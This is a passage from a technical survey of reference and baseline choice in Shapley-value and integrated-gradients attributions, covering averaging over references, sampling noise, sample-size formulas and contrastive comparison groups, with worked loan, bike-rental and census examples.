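Researchers who agree on which output is neutral can still choose different inputs. Morasso and colleagues would take the nearest neutral input, Hentschel would average over all the realistic ones, and *FRInGe* would take the one at the end of its sequence. As the example with $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ shows, these choices can divide the same total differently among the features when a model has more than one.

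No input is therefore neutral for every model and every purpose, and two of the proposals allow other references. *FRInGe* lets a user replace the even prediction with a tie between two chosen classes, which would suit someone asking why a model predicted one diagnosis rather than another. Hentschel calls the no-information comparison "canonical" but accepts that a rejected loan applicant may want a comparison with accepted applications instead.

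## What changes when attributions are averaged over many references?

If no single input is neutral, one response is to compare the input with many others and average the scores. When given a reference sample, SHAP software instead averages the model's outputs inside the value function, then computes one set of Shapley values from those averages. Merrick and Taly proved that both procedures give the same scores with marginal fill-in.

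### Why the two procedures agree

Let $D$ be the reference distribution and $r$ an input drawn from it. If $r$ were the only reference, the value function would be

$$v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal fill-in averages this output over the distribution, so for every group of features $S$,

$$v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[v_r(S)\bigr].$$

The change when feature $i$ joins the group $S$ is a difference between two such averages. Because both use the same references with the same weights, it is also the average of the separate differences:

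$$v_D(S \cup \{i\}) - v_D(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[v_r(S \cup \{i\}) - v_r(S)\bigr].$$

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of these changes. The weights, written $w_S$ here, depend only on the number of features in $S$ and in total, not on the reference. We can therefore move the average outside the sum:

$$\phi_i(D) = \sum_{S} w_S\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[v_r(S \cup \{i\}) - v_r(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\Bigl[\sum_{S} w_S \bigl(v_r(S \cup \{i\}) - v_r(S)\bigr)\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(r)\bigr].$$

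The hiring example gives a quick check. For the model that recommends only men who lift well, and an applicant who is both, the separate comparisons are:

| Compared with | Share of applicants | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who is not a good lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A man who is not a good lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| A man who is a good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

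The last row matches the marginal scores from the earlier section. Uniform fill-in and the product of marginals are the same kind of average, but they weight the comparisons differently and add a woman who lifts well, although the data contain no such woman.

Conditional fill-in draws from a different set of people for each $S$, so it is not an average of this kind. In the model that recommends every man, it gave lifting ability a score of 0.05. Lifting ability scores 0 against every individual applicant, so no weighting of the applicants could produce 0.05.

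The result also gives a way to compute the scores. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* compares each declined applicant in its simulation with 50 applicants who barely passed. With the credit record divided into six blocks, each comparison takes $2^6 = 64$ runs of the model, so the exact average takes 3,200 runs per applicant.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, applied the same idea to integrated gradients. Their method, expected gradients, averages the integrated-gradients scores over baselines drawn from the training data. The integral along the line is itself an average over positions $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so one formula covers both:

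$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - r_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + \alpha(x - r)\bigr)\right].$$

To estimate the averaged attribution, the software draws a training example and a random position on the line from that example to the input, computes the gradient there, and repeats. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the references.

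Erion and colleagues wanted to use attributions during training, for example to penalise a network whose scores differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, so they required a method that needed little computation. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations for each baseline. With expected gradients, one draw per training example was enough, because the errors averaged out over many training steps.

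Another reason to average over many references is that a fixed baseline gives zero attribution to any feature whose value equals the baseline's. Suppose a model's only feature is blood sugar, $s$, and its risk score is $f = (s - 5)^2$, so low and high levels are both dangerous. The reference patients have levels of 3, 5 and 7, and risk scores of 4, 0 and 4.

| Patient's blood sugar | Baseline of 0 | Average level, 5, as baseline | Average over the three patients |
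|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 22.3 |
| 5 | −25 | 0 | −2.7 |

The patient at 0 gets a score of zero for a fatal level when the baseline is 0, and the patient at 5 gets a score of zero for a normal level when the baseline is the average. Averaging over real patients gives both patients a nonzero score. The score of −2.7 for the patient at 5 is also consistent with the doctor's view in the previous section that a normal reading was good news.

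Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 benchmark measures, using synthetic data. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, mostly by a few percent or less. All the measures used the same kind of data and were closely related, so this is weaker evidence than 17 independent wins would be.

Expected gradients removes the need to choose a single baseline, but the user still has to choose a distribution of baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the question of whether this only postpones the problem. It also reports that expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients before the scores sum to the correct total, and leaves users to decide whether the extra samples are worthwhile.

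### Noisy copies as references

The same article connects expected gradients to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Let each reference be such a copy, $r = x + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise with an average of zero. Then $x_i - r_i = -\epsilon_i$, the point on the line is $x + (1 - \alpha)\epsilon$, and expected gradients becomes

$$\phi_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x + (1 - \alpha)\epsilon\bigr)\right].$$

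(The article leaves out the minus sign.) The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i + \epsilon_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \epsilon)\right].$$

The article calls the two methods quite similar but lists two differences. Expected gradients multiplies the slopes by the noise alone, and it takes them all along the line instead of only at the noisy copy.

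Changing the multiplier can change the attributions considerably. In the loan model, slopes are constant and the noise averages out, so expected gradients gives income and debt 0 each, while SmoothGrad times input gives +100 for income and −60 for debt. The zeros are correct for this comparison because the noisy copies have the same average score as the applicant.

For a smooth model and weak, independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, we can approximate the slope at the noisy point by the slope at $x$ plus a correction for curvature. The slope at $x$ drops out, again because the noise averages zero, which leaves

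$$\phi_i \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

When expected gradients uses noisy copies of the input as references, it shares most of its steps with SmoothGrad, but the two aren't interchangeable. Expected gradients then measures the output's curvature at the input, while SmoothGrad measures the output's slope there.

### Averaging the references first

Averaging the references into one input and making a single comparison takes much less computation than comparing the input with every reference. For the linear loan model, both methods give the same average scores, which is why the "average applicant" could stand in for all applicants there. Each score is $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, so its average over references is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the average of the $r_i$ values.

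It fails once features interact. Take $f = x_1 x_2$, the input (1, 1), and two equally likely references, (0, 2) and (2, 0). Against (0, 2), the value function is

- neither feature switched on, (0, 2): 0
- $x_1$ only, (1, 2): 2
- $x_2$ only, (0, 1): 0
- both, (1, 1): 1

If $x_1$ goes first, it adds 2 and $x_2$ then subtracts 1. If $x_2$ goes first, it adds 0 and $x_1$ then adds 1. The averages are 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. With (2, 0) as the reference, the averages are swapped, at −0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$.

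| Compared with | Output | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of the two attributions | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean reference, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean reference happens to equal the input, so there is no difference in output to attribute, even though the model outputs 1 for the input and 0 for both real references. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers in every row.

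Sarpong and Commey list the population mean and a sample from the training data as separate kinds of reference, but software has sometimes treated them as the same. According to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), an earlier version of DeepSHAP used the mean input as its only baseline. The paper shows that computing marginal Shapley values requires averaging the single-baseline attributions, unless the model is linear.

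A milder form of the same shortcut is still common. To save time, users often compress the reference sample with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows. The software then replaces each group with its average row, weighted by the group's size. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that the resulting scores estimate the Shapley values for the compressed population, not those for the full data. In the product example, one cluster would give scores of (0, 0) and two clusters would give (0.5, 0.5), and collecting more data would not close that gap.

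### How far the total moves

For any reference distribution $D$, the scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$. If we compute them for two distributions and subtract, $f(x)$ cancels:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(D_1) - \sum_i \phi_i(D_2) = \mathbb{E}_{D_2}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[f].$$

Pliatsika states as a lemma that, for any model, changing the references shifts the total attribution by exactly the difference in mean output. In the loan example, moving from the average applicant (output 50) to the average approved applicant (output 90) lowered the total by 40, from −10 to −50.

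The same thing happens in Merrick and Taly's bike-rental model, which is trained on real data to predict hourly rentals from five features. They explained its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May.

| Fill-in rule | Mean output | Total to explain | Hour | Temperature | Working day | Humidity | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 151 | 59 | 3 | 47 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Product of marginals | 141 | 69 | 6 | 50 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
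| Uniform | 128 | 82 | 3 | 60 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

The sum of the scores in each row matches the total to within 1, because of rounding. Switching from marginal to uniform fill-in raises the total by 23 rentals, and temperature accounts for 13 of them.

The lemma does not determine how the shift is divided among the features, and scores can change even when the total doesn't. As Hentschel (2026) explains in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, the references affect the starting value $v(\emptyset)$ only through their mean output, but the value for every partly filled group depends on their whole distribution. In the previous section's example, $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ at the input (3, 0), the neutral inputs gave scores of 2.44 and −0.44. The full population has the same mean output, 2, but gives scores of 2 and 0. Both pairs of scores add up to 2, so checking only the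 total would not reveal the difference.

### When a small mean comes from large scores

In the bike model, the mean score for the hour is 3 rentals out of 210 because its large positive and negative scores cancel. When Merrick and Taly looked at the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest score in absolute value in over 60% of them. A firm that converted the mean scores to percentages would report that the hour accounted for only 5% of the explanation.

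To find out what was cancelling, they used k-means to cluster the finished attributions. When k-means is used to compress a reference sample, it clusters the references instead. Each cluster here contains references that give similar scores for the 9 p.m. prediction.

| Share of references | Mean output | Hour | Temperature | Working day | Humidity | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
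| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 | −28 | 3 | −1 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 | 16 | 9 | −1 |

Compared with very quiet hours, which average 28 rentals and are probably mostly at night, 9 p.m. adds 140 rentals. Compared with the busiest hours, it subtracts 247. The hour scores, weighted by cluster size, average about 2, close to the reported mean of 3. Their absolute values average about 95, twice the figure for temperature.

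*Explainable AI for survival analysis* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case. The model is $f = 1000x_1 + x_2$, both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input is (0, 1). Averaged over many references, the scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. When the input is compared with a single reference, the score for $x_1$ typically has an absolute value of around 800, and it is larger in absolute value than the score for $x_2$ in about 99.9% of comparisons.

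They call these mean scores potentially misleading. The scores are misleading as a ranking of what the model relies on, but they correctly explain why this input's output is 1 above average. The value of $x_1$ is exactly average, so it can't explain any of the difference. In a linear model, averaging only moves the blind spot from the baseline's value to the population's average, so a pixel of average brightness scores 0, just as a black pixel did against a black image. The patient with average blood sugar got a nonzero score for it only because the risk model was curved.

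Quite different comparisons can also produce the same mean attributions. In the product example, a single reference at (0, 0) gives each feature 0.5, and so does the average over (0, 2) and (2, 0). But with either of those two references alone, one feature raises the output and the other lowers it.

### Who is in the average

Clustering is also useful when attributions don't cancel in the average. Merrick and Taly clustered the comparisons for the highly educated person in the census example, whose prediction was about 0.06. In this example, "relationship" means the person's role in the household.

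| References | Share | Mean output | Marital status | Relationship | Education | Capital gain | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.70 | −0.01 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
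| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.47 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Over half of the references are in cluster 2, where the average prediction is about as low as this person's. Comparing the person with these references explains almost nothing, and including them in the average dilutes the other comparisons. Without cluster 2, the mean score for marital status would be −0.21 instead of −0.10.

The mean of −0.03 for capital gain comes almost entirely from cluster 3, which contains 4.4% of the references. Capital gain explains most of the gap to those references, much as it dominated the scores under uniform fill-in, but almost none of the gap to the rest.

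Education has a mean score of only −0.01, but its score is +0.08 in cluster 4 and −0.47 in cluster 5. The references in cluster 5 presumably have even more education than this person. A reader who saw only the mean would think that the model had not used education, the most striking fact about the case.

The number of clusters is a judgement call. Merrick and Taly chose five arbitrarily, noting that using more clusters is more precise but makes the results harder to understand. Ter-Minassian and colleagues object that clusters can differ greatly in size, as they do here, and prefer quantiles, such as the median and quartiles.

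### Medians and weights

Ter-Minassian and colleagues designed median-SHAP for predicted survival times, where a few very long times can pull the mean up. The method replaces the mean inside the value function with the median. The scores then add up to the patient's prediction minus the median prediction, which is the prediction for a real person. In a study of 500 heart attack patients, that person was a 59-year-old with congestive heart failure and a heart rate of 117.

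They say the scores compare each patient with that median patient, but only their total does. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, the input is (0, 0), and the references are (0, 5), (6, 0) and (3, 4). The median output is 6, which belongs to (6, 0). A direct comparison with that reference gives scores of −6 and 0. Median-SHAP with marginal fill-in gives −2.5 and −3.5, because the reference that produces the median output changes as features are set to the input's values. The decomposition result doesn't apply here because medians, unlike averages, are not additive.

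The median-SHAP experiments used a second model that predicted only whether a patient would survive longer than the median. They tested whether median-SHAP scores for the first model resembled ordinary SHAP scores for the second. In both data sets, median-SHAP scores were closer to the second model's scores than the first model's ordinary SHAP scores were, for three of the four features listed. This result gives the method some support, but a test built around the median was likely to favour it.

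Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, object that expected gradients counts every baseline equally, and they use a weighted mean instead. By default, they use six baselines per photograph, including black, white and random noise. A baseline gets more weight if masking only a few of the pixels with the highest attributions under that baseline lowers the class score to a set level.

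Across seven image classifiers, weighting the references unequally improved deletion test results by 19% to 36% over equal weights. The test and the weighting both remove high-ranking pixels and track the class score, so they measure nearly the same thing. A separate overlap measure improved by 6% to 19%.

Weights are part of the reference distribution and can matter as much as its members. If (0, 2) is weighted three times as heavily as (2, 0) in the product example, the scores change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). The total stays at 1 because both references have the same output. Tran and colleagues also compute new weights for every photograph, so two photographs have different reference distributions even when they share kinds of baseline.

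### A comparison with nobody in particular

Averaging makes the scores less dependent on the quirks of one baseline. *FRInGe* cites a case from particle physics in which averaging over ordinary background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero. But the averaged scores may not correspond to any actual comparison. Ter-Minassian and colleagues note that averaging compares a patient with an "artificial" patient whose prediction equals the average. In the hiring example, no comparison with a single applicant produces the scores 0.05 and 0.45.

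Whether this is a problem depends on the question. If a lender asks why an applicant scored below the average of all applicants, the mean attributions explain the difference directly. Someone asking why a result differs from one particular case needs that case as the baseline. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with banks that want to know why a new forecast of loan losses differs from an earlier one. Averaging over many past forecasts would explain how the new forecast differs from their average instead of from the earlier forecast the bank asked about.

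Even when the mean is the right answer, it shouldn't appear alone. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the variance, the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the scores) and a plot of the single comparisons before relying on it. A useful report would give, besides the mean scores:

- the mean output of the references, so that readers can check the total
- the quartiles of each feature's score across single comparisons
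- how often each feature's score is positive, and how often it is the largest by size
- separate means for each cluster, with cluster sizes, if the plot shows distinct groups

For the bike prediction, the entry for the hour could give a mean attribution of +3, with cluster means from −247 to +140, and state that the hour had the largest attribution in over 60% of comparisons. Only the means add up to the total, so a chart of medians or quartiles shouldn't present them as parts of a sum. The spread across references differs from a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the mean and narrows as the reference sample grows.

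Getting these figures doesn't necessarily require more runs of the model. KernelSHAP averages the model's outputs over the references before it computes any scores, so its results don't include separate scores for each reference. A user can recover those scores by running KernelSHAP once per reference, with only that reference in the sample.

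## How stable are attributions when the reference sample is redrawn?

A reference population may have tens of thousands of members, and most software compares the input with only a sample of them. A sample of a hundred is common, and Merrick and Taly noted in 2019 that KernelSHAP raised a warning when a user supplied more. Drawing another hundred changes the scores, even though the model, the input and the population are the same.

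Redrawing the reference sample from the same population adds noise to the score, and a larger sample reduces that noise. Suppose that incomes in the loan example average 40 with a standard deviation of 20. The average income in a random sample of 100 applicants will usually fall between 36 and 44, so the score for income, $2 \times (50 - \text{sample average})$, will usually fall between +12 and +28 instead of being exactly +20. With 10,000 applicants, the range narrows to between about +19 and +21. More data from this population would not bring the score to −20, because that score came from a different comparison, with approved applicants.

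Pliatsika shows both kinds of change with a network that reads handwritten digits, taken from an example in SHAP's documentation. Two random sets of 100 reference images gave visibly different saliency maps for the same three digits. Many pixels near the bottom middle mattered only with the second set. Pliatsika then deliberately chose images of 1s and 7s as references, and the maps for a 1 or a 7 highlighted only pixels typical of those two digits. With 5s and 8s as references, the maps also highlighted features of 5s and 8s, such as the lower-left curve of an 8. These maps differ because choosing other digits as references changes the question, whereas the maps from the two random sets differ only by chance. A reader who sees a single map can't tell how much of it is due to chance.

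On a similar task, Hentschel redrew a sample of 100 references 1,000 times, keeping everything else fixed, to measure how much the scores depend on which references happen to be drawn. The scores changed by about 10% of their typical size, and the ten most important pixels overlapped by about 92% between two draws.

### A confidence interval for each score

With marginal fill-in, a Shapley value is an average of scores against single references, so the usual confidence interval for an average applies. Merrick and Taly give the 95% interval for feature $i$ as

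$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\, s_i}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of references, $\bar\phi_i$ is the average of the single-reference scores, and $s_i$ is their standard deviation. They computed it for two features of the bike-rental prediction:

| References | Hour | Working day |
|---|---|---|
| 100, drawn at random | −36 to 15 | −1 to 12 |
| Full test set | 0.0 to 5.1 | 0.6 to 2.0 |

The score for the hour was −10 with the sample of 100 and +3 with the full test set. Without the interval, a reader of the first result would have concluded that the hour lowered the prediction.

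The first interval implies that the hour's single-reference scores have a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. Large positive and negative scores cancel in the average, but their spread makes the average hard to estimate. The interval for the full test set is a tenth as wide, which by the formula requires about a hundred times as many references.

Some software samples the orders in which features switch on, which adds a second source of noise. To handle this, Merrick and Taly draw new orders with each reference and treat each resulting score as one observation. The same formula then accounts for both sources of noise, provided that the estimate for each reference is unbiased.

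The interval can be too narrow when a few unusual references strongly affect the score. In the census example, the whole score for capital gain came from the 4.4% of references with very high predictions. A random sample of 100 will usually contain between one and eight of them, so the score will usually fall between about −0.01 and −0.06. A sample of 50 has about a one in ten chance of containing none. The score would then be close to zero with a very narrow interval, and the user couldn't tell from the sample that anything was wrong.

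### From 100 references to 1,000

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how fast the noise shrinks in practice. They trained a small neural network on the records of 31,442 admissions to predict deaths in intensive care, and explained its predictions for another 13,476. For each sample size, they drew 100 reference samples from the training data.

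Going from 100 to 1,000 references should cut the variance of a score tenfold. The actual reduction ranged from 5-fold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium, and was somewhat more than tenfold for most of the 21 variables.

The stability of the variable ranking improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total absolute scores over all patients and compared the rankings from different draws. One measure, which equals 1 when neighbouring variables always keep their order, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. A looser measure, based on whether the same variables fall in each quarter of the ranking, rose from 0.87 to 0.92. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle.

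Rankings for a whole data set can also look steadier than the explanation of any one case. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of slag-based binders, tried 50, 100, 150 and 200 references and found that the average absolute scores barely changed. This is weak evidence about individual scores, as the loan model shows. If the sample's average income is 42 instead of 40, every applicant's score for income falls by 4. Positive scores shrink and negative scores grow in size, so the average absolute score changes by less than 1% if incomes follow a normal distribution. But the score for the applicant with income 50 falls from 20 to 16.

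### One borrower, five explanations

The most detailed study of individual explanations is *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues. They used four data sets (two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes) and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (another tree-based method), a standard neural network, and a transformer designed for tables. For each person in the test data, they kept the trained model fixed, drew a sample of 100 references five times, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

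Their opening example is a loan applicant whom the transformer classified as a bad credit risk with 94% confidence. In one run, the three most important features were credit amount, number of existing credits, and loan length. In another, they were savings, checking account status, and credit history. Over five runs, the number of existing credits ranked from 2nd to 11th. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

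On a larger data set, disagreement was common. The table gives the transformer's results with randomly drawn references.

| Data set | People explained | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Pairs with different top-three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

In the Give Me Some Credit data, where the task is to predict serious late payment, 67.7% of borrowers had a top-ranked feature that changed at least once across the five runs. A lender that states the top-ranked feature as the main reason for a refusal would often give a different reason after a rerun.

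In German Credit, some of the noise came from KernelSHAP's own sampling. The data set has 16 features, so KernelSHAP had to sample the groups of features it switched on, and the researchers could not fully control that sampling. Even with all the training data as references, 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks had different top-three sets under most of the sampling methods. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so the software could evaluate all 1,024 groups. The redrawn references are therefore the likely cause of the 42.9%.

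### Small changes in scores, large changes in rank

Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the score vectors from two runs, and by that measure the explanations looked stable. The share of pairs above their threshold rounded to 0% for every data set and model.

The distance between two runs measures how far the scores move, but even a small move can change the ranking when the gap between two features' scores is also small. Suppose one run gives three features scores of 0.020, 0.018 and 0.005, and the next gives 0.018, 0.020 and 0.005. The distance between the runs is about 0.003, but the leading feature has changed.

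The thresholds make the contrast look sharper than it is. The researchers set the distance threshold at the typical gap between two randomly generated explanations whose scores add up to 0.4. With ten features, their formula gives about 0.125, more than forty times the distance in the example. This is lenient for Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers pay seriously late and many scores are tiny. The threshold for the top-three set was so strict that replacing one feature exceeded it. The 42.9% figure for the leading feature is better evidence of instability because it doesn't depend on either threshold.

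Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) and uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Feature rankings generally varied more for the uncertain predictions, but on Give Me Some Credit they varied as much or more for the confident ones with several types of model. This is probably because most confident predictions in that dataset are of low risk, which is close to the average. The scores then add up to only a small difference, and small gaps between features are easy to reverse. The model's confidence also depends only on its output for the input, so it doesn't directly measure noise from the references.

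Attributions were more stable with more references. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 references to 19% with 1,600. Computing one set of explanations for all 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours with 100 references, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of references, so 1,600 would take about 16 days for all the borrowers but under three minutes for one, which is practical for a lender that has to explain a single refusal.

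### Why agreement between reruns is not enough

In Hwang and colleagues' tests, compressing the reference sample with k-means made reruns agree much more closely. But the scores then describe the compressed population, as the previous section explained.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if income is above 50 and 0 otherwise, and four reference applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 40 and 90. Their average output is 0.25, so an applicant with income 60 gets a score of 0.75 for income. If k-means merges the four into one applicant with the average income of 45, the reference output is 0 and the score is 1. Every rerun also gives 1, because the income of 90 is always averaged with the three lower ones.

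Hwang and colleagues compared each method with scores computed from the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance from those scores was 0.026 to 0.051 for k-means, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 for random samples. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison, since some of the neural network results came from runs whose outputs did not match. For the tree, the set of top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random samples. A user who judged the methods only by agreement between reruns would have picked k-means, the less accurate method. Similarly, fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable without making the first draw more accurate.

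Choosing real rows more carefully avoids some of this problem. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses an algorithm called kernel thinning to pick a small set of rows whose distribution closely matches the full data. On five data sets, kernel thinning reduced the error of SHAP scores by 21% to 45% compared with random samples of the same size. In broader tests, it often needed a half to a third as many references to match the accuracy of random sampling.

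Kernel thinning reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but on German Credit and Diabetes the share was slightly higher than with random samples.

Hentschel's set of observed inputs with near-neutral predictions has no sampling noise, because the model and the data determine it completely. Unlike a k-means summary, it changes the reference population by design. It suits someone who wants a comparison with near-neutral cases, but it does not replace a larger sample of all applicants.

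### How many references are enough?

No fixed number of references works for every model. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of background light in images from a Hubble camera, cites SHAP's documentation as saying that 100 to 1,000 references are generally adequate. Its researchers chose 250 after finding that more did not improve their results. In the bike-rental prediction, the hour's score of 3 would still be uncertain by about ±16 rentals with 250 references.

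The number depends on the spread of the single-reference scores and on what the reader needs from them. If the reader needs a score to within a margin $m$, rearranging the confidence interval gives

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\, s_i}{m}\right)^2.$$

To get the hour's score to within 5 rentals, with $s_i = 130$, takes about 2,600 references.

If the reader needs to know which of two features ranks higher, the gap between them matters instead. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, derive the number of samples needed to separate features $i$ and $j$ at the 5% level:

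$$N = \left(\frac{1.96}{\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j}\right)^2 \bigl(s_i^2 + s_j^2\bigr).$$

In the bike example, it would take about 40 references to distinguish temperature's score of 47 from the hour's score of 3, and about 4,000 to distinguish humidity's score of 7 from the hour's. The formula assumes that the two features' scores come from independent samples of references. When both scores come from the same references, it is more accurate to replace $s_i^2 + s_j^2$ with the variance, across references, of the difference between the two scores.

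These formulas lead to a practical procedure:

1. Choose the reference population, and decide whether the reader needs a score, its sign or a ranking.
2. Draw a pilot sample of about 100 references, compute the scores against each one, and record how long it takes. Yuan and colleagues recommend such a pilot because the cost of a larger sample follows from it by simple proportion.
3. Calculate the required $N$ from the pilot. If the population contains a small group with unusual outputs, make sure that the sample is large enough to include many of its members.
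4. Use the whole population if that is affordable. Otherwise, draw a fresh random sample of the required size.
5. Repeat the calculation with a few more fresh samples, and compare the leading features as well as the scores. If the results vary more than the intervals suggest, check whether the software is also sampling groups or orders of features.

The sample in step 4 should be fresh because, as Goldwasser and Hooker warn, adding data until a ranking becomes significant produces too many false positives. Each repeated test is another chance of getting one. Their formula also gives an $N$ that is only just large enough to reach the significance threshold. They suggest adding a small buffer, such as 10%, but even if the pilot estimated the gap perfectly, the odds of a significant result would be only slightly better than even. Doubling $N$ would raise the chance to about 80%.

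Some rankings will remain uncertain. Goldwasser and Hooker tested explanations of 30 people in the German Credit data, and for more than a quarter of them they could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% level. If the required $N$ is impractical, the features should be reported as tied, and a lender should not name one of them as the main reason just because it came first in a single run.

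## Which comparison group answers the question being asked?

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* points out that different reference distributions define different target values. Which one to use depends on what someone wants to know, and increasing the sample size doesn't settle that choice.

### Why this rather than that

Suppose a train was late on Tuesday. One passenger asks why it was late when Monday's train was on time, and another asks why it was late when Tuesday's other trains were on time. Snow along the whole line answers the first question but not the second.

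In a 2019 review of how people explain things, Tim Miller concluded that people asking for an explanation always ask "Why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is an outcome that didn't happen. Kumar and colleagues, who apply the review to Shapley values, note that Miller credits the idea to Peter Lipton's 1990 work. In psychology, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller had made a similar argument in 1986 with norm theory, which holds that people judge an event by comparing it with the normal alternatives it brings to mind.

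Attributions that satisfy completeness fit this form, where P is the model's output for the input and Q is its output for the reference. If the reference is the whole population, Q is the average output. Kumar and colleagues object that the average may be an outcome nobody could expect. In the hiring example, the average was 0.9, although the model returned only 0 or 1. Merrick and Taly treat each member of the reference distribution as a foil, so every Q is the output for a particular reference.

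Their own example is a program that gives a student's work a B+. They say the proper comparison is with work that got an A−, the next grade up, and not with everything the program graded. Suppose the program grades essays by adding up points for argument, style and sources:

| | Argument | Style | Sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This essay (B+) | 30 | 28 | 27 | 85 |
| Average of all essays | 25 | 20 | 27 | 72 |
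| Average A− essay | 30 | 29 | 32 | 91 |

Compared with all essays, the scores are +5 for argument, +8 for style and 0 for sources. Compared with A− essays, they are 0, −1 and −5. The first comparison answers a teacher who wonders why this essay beat the class average. A student who hoped for an A− needs the second, because sources account for most of the shortfall but score 0 in the first.

Choosing a better foil also answers part of another objection from Kumar and colleagues. In their example, a beetle grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and lives at certain temperatures. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If the foil is a beetle with neither mutation at another temperature, Shapley values give temperature 2/3 of the credit and each mutation 1/6. Temperature gets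 all the credit if the foil has the same mutations and differs only in temperature, but the split remains for any foil that differs in all three respects.

Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately. They divide the work into three steps: formulate the question, approximate the scores, and explain them with a suitable summary. The person chooses the references in the first step, before the software computes anything.

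### One output, several foils

Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers from Lending Club, an online lender, will default. They assumed a threshold that accepts 15% of applications and looked at a high-income borrower who was rejected with a score of 0.28.

| Compared with | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
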